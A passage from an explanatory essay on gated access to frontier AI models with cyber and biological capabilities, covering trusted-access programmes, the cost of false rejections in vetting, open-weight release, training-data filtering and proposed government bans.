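OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to "select institutions" with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause some researchers a lot of difficulty. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes being refused after passing the identity check, although Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. OpenAI's support staff reportedly had no way to escalate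 the case. This is a single complaint, and the researcher suspected a software fault, but an outside appeal would have helped whatever the cause.

Individuals can qualify for the lower tiers, and small testing firms without a major accreditation can offer Anthropic other evidence, such as two certified testers and a recent client reference. Ordinary models are enough for much security work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) also describes a scheme in which firms such as Accenture and IBM use restricted models on behalf of clients. This is little help to an independent researcher who can't afford a consultancy and wants to do the work herself.

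#### A stated purpose can be false

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them are attackers. The checks catch nine of the attackers but also reject 5% of the honest applicants. One attacker gets in and about 500 honest people are refused, so more than 98% of the people refused are honest.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the nine would have done and how easily the 500 can find another way to work. Identity checks also discourage some liars from applying, and monitoring may catch the one who got in. Monitoring is more useful against a cyberattack, which usually takes many requests, than against someone who needs a single crucial answer about a pathogen. Biology therefore needs stricter vetting, along with controls on laboratory materials that don't depend on the AI company.

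#### Models that anyone can download have no gate

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up all of these controls. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI with powerful cyber capabilities could be widely available, including to malicious actors, within six to 12 months, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. If a downloadable model can do the same work as Mythos, restricting access to Mythos mainly burdens people who obey the rules.

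A delay can still be valuable in cybersecurity. If defenders get a capability a year before attackers do, they can find and repair many of the flaws it would expose, though any they don't repair will remain when the year ends. In biosecurity, a year may not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that safeguards have less to block. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this with small models and found that the missing biological knowledge was hard to restore through further training, although the models could still use that knowledge if someone supplied it. This approach suits biology better than cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is largely the ability to write and understand software.

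A government could forbid the release of models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities. That would also deny them to researchers who cannot pass the companies' vetting and to hospitals that want to run a model on their own computers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended monitoring them instead. Models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion needs fresh evidence. Foreign developers might ignore an American ban, and no government can recall the copies people have already downloaded.
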